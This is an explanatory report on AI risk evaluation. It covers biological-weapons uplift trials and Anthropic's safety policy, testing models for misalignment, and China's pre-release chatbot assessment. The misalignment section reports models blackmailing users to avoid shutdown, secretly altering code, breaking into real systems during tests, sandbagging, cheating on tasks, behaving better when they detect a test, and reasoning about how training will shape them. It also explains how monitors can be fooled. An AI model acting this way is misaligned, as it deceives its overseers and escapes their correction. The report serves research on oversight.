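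Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to its policy's threshold to rule out the danger. The threshold applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. A model past it needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In May 2025 Anthropic activated them for Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold, and released Sonnet 4 without them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the protections are meant to make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. They include classifiers, programs that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous biological content.

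Trials with people were rare at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial for only Anthropic.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Carrying out a plan takes laboratory work, which depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and fairly basic laboratory protocols and saw no uplift. But the participants without a model did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had assumed.

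*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later and much larger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025 with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the non-profit Sentinel Bio. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants had goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

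The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). In the model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62.

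The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is good evidence against a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Why the results differ

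The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's ratio of 2.53 falls within Active Site's range, though barely, and the trials scored different things. Anthropic's trial gave plans credit for the parts they got right, while the laboratory trial's main measure required people to finish three tasks. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made critical errors, so both groups might have scored zero if Deloitte had marked the plans only as workable or unworkable. When Hong and colleagues gave credit for partial progress, the model group did better.

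Novices may also fail to get a model's best performance. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. On the VCT they averaged 27.7 per cent, better than the experts. But models alone often scored higher than novices using them, by 49 per cent to 25 per cent on one molecular biology test. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although heavier users were no more successful at growing cells.

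A model helps less when people can find the same help elsewhere. Novices with models did no better than the control group on Zhang and colleagues' long virology task, probably because every participant had received the key scientific paper. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling pieces of DNA, which is a harder task.

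Construct validity is the question of whether a test measures what it is said to measure. The VCT may be an excellent measure of how well a model answers troubleshooting questions and still be a poor measure of how much it helps a novice, who may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Ho and Berg (2025) asked in the title of an article published soon after the ASL-3 decision, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

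The laboratory trial is also an imperfect measure. The work was easier than a real attempt because the trial supplied the materials and split the project into separate tasks, but it was harder because people were limited to four hours a day for eight weeks. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case tells us little about the average novice, but one person that determined might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

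### Saturation and elicitation

A test is saturated when the leading models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express a question's power to tell models apart as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading models, and z is a number from 0 to 1 for how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have trained their models towards it. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals capability. As models improve, c rises and the old questions become less useful, while new ones that are hard enough require scarce and expensive experts to write them.

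Saturation is a particular problem for tests meant to rule out a danger, which made up most of Anthropic's evaluations of Opus 4. If a model fails such a test, it presumably lacks the capability, but if it passes, it may or may not be dangerous. Once Claude had outscored the experts on the VCT, the test could no longer rule out the danger. Small differences in score also mean little. When Anthropic updated its software for running the VCT, Mythos 5's score rose from 56 to 59 per cent and Opus 5's fell from 59 to 55, reversing their order.

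The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get out of a model and what it could do with better prompts, better tools or more computing time. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may deliberately underperform.

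Because models now score near the maximum on the written tests, Anthropic depends heavily on expert opinion. It treats its recent leading models as able to help with known weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1. It is harder to determine whether they have reached CB-2, the threshold at which a model could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

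Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. Experts rated that model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the level of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. It notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological findings. It also says that one automated test may not have drawn out the model's full ability, because the model had about $50 of computing while the humans it competed with had two to three hours of highly paid time.

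### If-then commitments

The ASL-3 decision followed an "if-then" design, which Anthropic introduced in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model exceeded a set level of capability, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, because it requires little of developers until a test gives cause for concern. Other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and several laws now require developers to publish one.

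An if-then rule works only if someone can tell when a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic loosened its rule as this became harder. In October 2024 it stopped specifying the tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic explained that biology had become a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials had not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty weakened the case for action.

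Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For more advanced capabilities, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not enable a catastrophe, but it stops short of promising to meet that standard regardless of what its rivals do. It commits to delaying development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable models.

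*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer check whether Anthropic has kept its word by comparing a test score with a fixed threshold.

A company can also fail to apply its safeguards properly after deciding that it needs them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Safeguards can also be too broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology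 queries when it launched the model, which shut out ordinary researchers as well as attackers. It later narrowed the block.

### From uplift to expected harm

Uplift is only one part of an estimate of risk. The extra harm to expect from a model each year is roughly

extra harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × S,

where N is the number of attempts to make and use a weapon, p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, p₁ is the chance with it, and S is the average number of deaths from a success. If uplift u is the ratio of p₁ to p₀, this becomes

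extra harm = N × p₀ × (u − 1) × S.

Suppose, for illustration, that people make five attempts a year, that 1 in 10,000 attempts would succeed without a model, and that a success kills a million people on average. An uplift of 1.42, Active Site's estimate for a typical task, would then add 210 expected deaths a year. An uplift of 2.53, the ratio in Anthropic's planning trial, would add 765, less than four times as many. If 1 in 1,000 attempts would succeed without a model, both figures would be ten times higher.

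No test of a model can give a value for N or S. Trials can partly inform p₀ because they include people working without a model, but the 6.6 per cent success rate of Active Site's control group covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. Even the values of u come from scores for plans and success on typical laboratory tasks, neither of which is the chance of carrying out an attack.

Developers and intelligence agencies can learn something about N. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before release, said it contained examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But such reports include only detected attempts, and N may rise if models make an attack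 look easier.

The formula also assumes that every attacker can use the model freely. If only a fraction of them can get past its safeguards, the extra harm falls in proportion. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, so the fraction who could get past them in 2025 may have been close to 1. Stronger classifiers should have reduced that fraction since then, at least for models that have them.

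### How much risk is acceptable

Even with a precise estimate of expected harm, someone would have to decide how much harm is acceptable. Established industries try to decide this in advance. Aviation regulators, for example, expect any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that setting criteria for acceptable risk is a standard early step in risk management, but that safety practices in frontier AI often do not fit the established frameworks. Anthropic did set a limit before its planning trial, a ratio of 2.8, but the limit applied to a test score, and nobody knows how to convert that score into a number of deaths.

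A limit on deaths would be clearer but hard to apply. With the illustrative numbers above, a limit of 300 expected deaths a year would allow the model if Active Site's figure were right and forbid it if Anthropic's were. If p₀ were ten times higher, the limit would forbid the model whichever figure were right.

A fixed limit also ignores a model's benefits. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish regular risk reports explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Critics could object that the company making this judgment profits from the release, while most of the people at risk have no say.

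Companies also disagree with their critics about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of other available models. If a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company that withholds its own prevents little harm and gives up the benefits. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

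But every developer can use this argument, and the baseline shifts each time one does. Suppose that an attacker had a 1 per cent chance of success with the tools of 2023, and that each of five later models raises that chance by a fifth over the model before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model makes little difference, but after the fifth release the chance is about 2.5 per cent.

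A fixed baseline prevents this drift. Anthropic judged Opus 4 against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, and its current threshold for novel weapons still refers to 2023 models. But a fixed baseline is a poor way to estimate how much withholding one more model would reduce the risk, especially once people can download the weights of a similar model.

Under Anthropic's policy, if the company considers the industry's overall risk to be high and uses an argument from marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve. These requirements expose the reasoning to criticism, but Anthropic still decides whether its own argument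 is good enough. A regulator could instead limit the combined risk from all the developers in its jurisdiction, which no company can do alone. Anthropic says in the policy that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

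## Testing whether a model is misaligned

A misaligned model is disposed to act against the intentions of the people responsible for it, so it could cause harm without anyone asking it to. It might deceive its users, sabotage the work its developer gives it, or copy itself to computers outside the developer's control. Tests for misalignment therefore measure a model's propensity to do such things rather than its capability. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long assessment of this danger in its own models, and an outside group reviewed the assessment in October.

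### Anthropic's case for a low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. The strongest were Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The Next Web noted that Anthropic had rated it very low in February.

Anthropic did not count sloppy code or honest mistakes as misalignment. It considered eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or escaping. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), works through the argument claim by claim. At its centre is a product of three factors, which Anthropic applies to each kind of misalignment:

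risk = P × H × U,

where P is the probability that the misalignment exists, H is the harm to expect if it does and nothing intervenes, and U is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic offered separate evidence for each factor. It argued that P is small because earlier Claude models had not been severely misaligned and its tests of the current models had found nothing severe. It also drew on what it had learned from training processes designed to produce bad behaviour. It argued that H is small because the models probably cannot carry out a harmful plan in secret, since they are bad at complicated reasoning unless they write it down, and bad at disguising what they do. To keep U low, Anthropic runs automated checks on records of its staff's use of the models, reviews code changes, restricts what the models can access and protects their weights.

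The company was most confident that its model was not pervasively misaligned, because somebody should have noticed a problem that affected behaviour in so many situations. It was less sure about context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. Together, its claims implied a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" to allow for uncertainty. Mowshowitz accepts the rating but doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, since the narrow circumstance could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. He also objects that a company's precautions against eight dangers it has thought of provide little evidence about the ones it hasn't.

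### METR's review

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley that studies what AI agents can do and how dangerous they are. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which corresponds to H in the formula, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

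An argument that rests on H may not hold for long. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being severely misaligned, a 1 per cent chance of managing to cause a catastrophe if it is, and safeguards that fail half the time. The risk of catastrophe is 1 in 2,000. If a more capable successor would manage to cause one 40 per cent of the time, the risk would rise to 1 in 50, even if alignment and the company's safeguards stayed the same. A regulator that accepted METR's reasoning would have to reassess the risk after every substantial gain in capability.

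METR called the Anthropic report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This second doubt makes the "low" rating weaker evidence that the risk is low. For example, a regulator might initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" rating 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, but also 60 per cent of the time when it is high, the rating should reduce the regulator's estimate only to about 14 per cent.

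The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz reached a similar view from public facts. Anthropic had run about 141,000 cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. Claude broke into real systems in three of these tests, and Anthropic did not notice until incidents at OpenAI prompted a search.

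Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, for which Anthropic shared extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

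ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied publicly to METR's November findings. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture. He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. A government inspector with a legal right to the data could read those details without publishing them. METR, by contrast, depends on an invitation, although Anthropic has now committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

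### Why propensity is harder to test than capability

To find out what a model can do, testers push it as hard as they can, and one success is enough to show that it has a capability. This approach doesn't work for testing propensity, which is what a model tends to do when given the choice. If a tester orders a model to lie and it does, that shows it follows orders, but not whether it would lie unprompted. To find that out, the tester must build a situation that looks real to the model, make lying useful in it, and leave the choice to the model.

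Many such situations are possible, and a model may behave well in nearly all of them. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran frontier models as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations. Some models secretly altered code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. In experiments a year earlier, models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. These results prove that such behaviour is possible, but a regulator can't infer from them how common it is, because researchers design these scenarios to bring out misbehaviour, and an ordinary customer may never create anything similar.

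People may also disagree about what counts as a failure, whereas a virology question has a right answer. For example, Lynch and colleagues list coaching a whistleblower among their four alignment failures, but some readers would want a model to do that. A government that tests for misalignment has to decide whose intentions the model should follow, because the developer, the customer and the public may want different things.

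### The rule of three

Even with perfect scenarios, clean results exclude less than they seem to. Say that a model misbehaves with probability p each time it runs, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

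(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If people then use the model a billion times, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean a million failures. To lower that limit to one in a billion, the tester would need three billion runs without a failure, which would cost $300 million at an assumed 10 cents each. Testing agents that work for hours would cost far more.

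Most failures among a billion uses would do little damage. But a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe cares about the severe ones, which are presumably much rarer, and the rarer a failure is, the more test runs it takes to rule it out.

The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a monitor catches only a fraction s of failures, the bound rises to 3/(s × n), so missing half of them raises a bound of one in 1,000 to one in 500. The assumption that runs are independent matters even more. Three thousand runs might be 100 repetitions of each of 30 scenarios, and repeating a scenario does not test the model in situations that nobody thought to include. Even if the 30 scenarios were a random sample of the situations the model meets, and it behaved well in all of them, it could still misbehave in nearly 10 per cent of situations.

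A developer can examine many more cases by searching records of its models at work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search, made after the break-ins, of roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work for signs that Claude had reached the internet. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four already known, one of which an earlier, narrower search had missed. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare in those transcripts, but it provides little evidence about sabotage that needs no internet access, because the scan was not designed to find it.

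The rule of three can be too pessimistic because it ignores what testers already know. If ten similar models have behaved well for years, an eleventh that came from similar training deserves some trust before anyone tests it. Anthropic makes a similar argument from its earlier models, but lists as a limitation that propensities might change suddenly as models get larger, which would make the older models' good behaviour a poor guide.

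### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score was the probability that a model would rate a random test sample as more test-like than a random sample of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

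Those models had been asked to look for tests, but some models also do so without being asked. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words, and reported signs of unspoken awareness in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The two figures come from different tests and methods, so they do not show that awareness doubled, but the second suggests that counting a model's remarks will miss many cases.

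At least some models behave better when they think they are being tested, though a model may also recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an attempt to train models not to break rules secretly. The training cut such covert actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent of cases for OpenAI's model o3. The researchers also found that awareness of being evaluated made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests, and might disappear in real use.

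In February 2026, Apollo gave up on formally assessing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. METR (2026) also argued in March that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's own alignment assessment.

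Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that by August Anthropic had conceded that its models might recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believed, and that its methods for measuring this were imperfect. The company also said that models might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Sandbagging would also undermine the capability tests, and therefore the part of the argument that METR found most convincing.

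Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote during one of the real break-ins that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. More realistic tests would not solve this problem, because a model that has encountered many of them has more reason to suspect that a real situation is another test.

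Evaluation awareness also weakens the rule of three. If a model recognises a fraction a of the tests and always behaves well in those, only (1 − a) × n runs are informative. With 3,000 clean runs and 29 per cent recognised, the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 700. This increase is modest, but the calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. Tests of the most serious misbehaviour may be the easiest to recognise, because real users rarely leave an agent alone with an unguarded copy of its own weights. If a model recognises all of those tests, clean runs provide no evidence about whether it would misbehave in that way in real use.

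### Comparing models, and catching one in the act

Regulators can learn something from imperfect tests by giving the same ones to many models. In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
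| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A regulator could conclude that these models behave very differently under the same conditions, and that a developer can build a highly capable model that rarely cheats on these tasks. It could reasonably ask xAI and Google why two of their models cheat in more than half of runs. It would also have reason to test each model individually, because Google's two results are so far apart that knowing who developed a model does little to predict how often it cheats.

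The tracker does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8 per cent of real tasks, because its 25 scenarios cover few of the situations an agent will meet. If that rate did hold, the model would cheat in about 8,000 of every million tasks. Some of the gap between models could also reflect differences in how well they recognise a test. Cheating on a task is very different from planning a catastrophe, since a model may take shortcuts without any larger aim, and one with a dangerous aim might carefully avoid them. Now that the tracker is public, developers can also train their models to do well on it.

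*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons, without being prompted to, about how its actions during training will affect future models. A model that acts on such reasoning could influence what it becomes. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

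One clear example is enough to show that a behaviour occurs, so a regulator could stop treating this kind of reasoning as hypothetical and require developers to search their training records for it. The finding does not show how often other models do the same, or whether GLM-5.3's goals are good or bad. Written reasoning also does not always fully explain why a model acted, and if a developer penalised such passages during training, later models might stop writing this reasoning down.

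### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity, could get round some of these problems because they do not depend on what a model writes. They have already revealed some evaluation awareness that was not visible from behaviour alone, as with Mythos Preview. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that the original scores overstated how well it behaved.

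*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to an inspection. The researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and failed. Four teams are too few to give a success rate, and the successful ones used the training data as well as interpretability. But the result suggests that a regulator restricted to the public version of a model would be at a serious disadvantage.

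In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team was finding it easier to translate the networks' internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

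Readings from tools that translate a model's internal activity into words are poor grounds for licensing or banning the model. The translation can be wrong, and there is usually no known correct answer to check it against. If a tool reports "deception" while a model is editing a novel about a swindler, it may have detected a thought about lying rather than an intention to lie. A reading that shows no misalignment is also weak evidence, since the tool may not recognise the kind the model has. If a developer trained its models to produce better readings, they might learn to avoid setting off the tool without becoming safer.

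A regulator can still use readings of a model's internals to decide what to investigate. If a model shows strong internal signs of recognising a safety test, the regulator can give that test less weight and ask for another. The regulator can also check the tools by planting flaws in models, as Marks and colleagues did, and counting how many the developer's monitors find. Even if the monitors found all of twenty planted flaws, their true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 14 per cent, and the flaws that people know how to plant may be easier to find than the ones that arise by accident.

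## China's security assessment before public release

In China, a company needs government clearance before opening a chatbot to the public. Officials had cleared 1,245 generative AI services by the end of October 2026. The clearance tests check whether a model gives unacceptable answers, mostly on political and social subjects. They are much easier to run than tests for dangerous capabilities or misalignment, because a reviewer can usually judge an answer by reading it.

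### Who must file

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the process.

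According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, the phrase covers nearly all public chatbots and image generators, though it sounds narrow. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who guided companies through the process in 2024. The lawyers described two parallel procedures: an older algorithm registration, which is largely a formality, and a much tougher one that the CAC added for generative AI.

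A developer must file for clearance if its model runs a public app, however little compute it took to train. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal guide from August 2026, explains that the Measures do not cover research or internal tools that offer no service to the public. A developer's staff can therefore use even a very large model internally without clearance.

A company that connects its app to an already cleared model only has to register with the local CAC office. It must file in full if it trains its own model, deploys an open-source model without clearance, or alters a cleared model so much that it controls a new one. Unlike the EU, Chinese regulators have not published a figure for how much alteration requires a full filing. Foreign companies also need clearance. ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) reports that Apple obtained it on 8 July 2026 for Apple Intelligence, the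 AI system on its phones.

### What the provider tests

TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, sets the pass marks. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting violence or spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

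A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), replaced this document in November 2025. It keeps the same 31 risks and the same marks. Companies that have to meet the standard, including Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
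|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

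Some of these numbers are more binding than others. In 2024 the percentages were required, but the sizes of the question banks were only recommended. The 2025 standard keeps the 90 per cent mark in its main text and puts the question banks and refusal marks in an appendix of reference methods.

The limit on needless refusals stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. It also has a political purpose. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot has to discuss them in a way that the authorities accept.

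A sample of 1,000 answers gives a fairly precise score. A model that answers acceptably 88 per cent of the time has only about a 3 per cent chance of scoring at least 90 per cent. If its provider drew ten fresh samples and reported the best, the chance would rise to roughly a quarter. The provider also writes the questions and can make them easier.

A high overall score can hide a serious weakness. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. In a bank of 2,000, the minimum 50 questions on terrorism and extremism make up 2.5 per cent, so a model could fail all of them and still score above 90 per cent overall. A model could also pass the refusal test after wrongly answering every question on one risk, because the minimum 20 questions make up 4 per cent of a bank of 500 and the model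 may wrongly answer up to 5 per cent.

### What officials check, and what happens on failure

A provider can test its own service or hire an outside assessor. Under the 2024 document, if it tests the service itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report. If the service does not meet a requirement, the provider must explain why and either prove that another measure works equally well or describe how it will fix the problem.

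The provider submits this report with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling data and its user agreement. It also gives the provincial CAC office accounts for trying out the model before launch. People interviewed for Bit Wise disagreed about what happens next. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, others said they only forward the file to the national CAC, and some lawyers believed outside agencies do the testing. The CAC has not published what these tests cover, but everyone interviewed expected them to focus on content.

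A provider cannot fail the assessment outright. If officials are dissatisfied, the provider adjusts the model and tries again, and some may do this for a long time. Since the CAC publishes only successful filings, outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 per cent of the country's 305 models had clearance, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have applied.

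Angela Huyue Zhang has described the filing process as registration, while Matt Sheehan has argued that officials turned it into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Sheehan's description fits better, because a public service cannot lawfully launch until the CAC accepts its filing.

Some companies launch without clearance. An enforcement campaign that began in April 2026 made missing filings and registrations one of its priorities. In its first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products for various violations, according to Mondaq.

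### How many services, and how long it takes

The register grew from 302 services at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, to 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives the CAC's latest totals, for the end of October 2026: 1,245 services with full clearance and 955 applications that had registered locally because they use a cleared model. The CAC cleared 133 services in September and October. These figures count services, so they can't be used to determine how many separate models or companies are involved.

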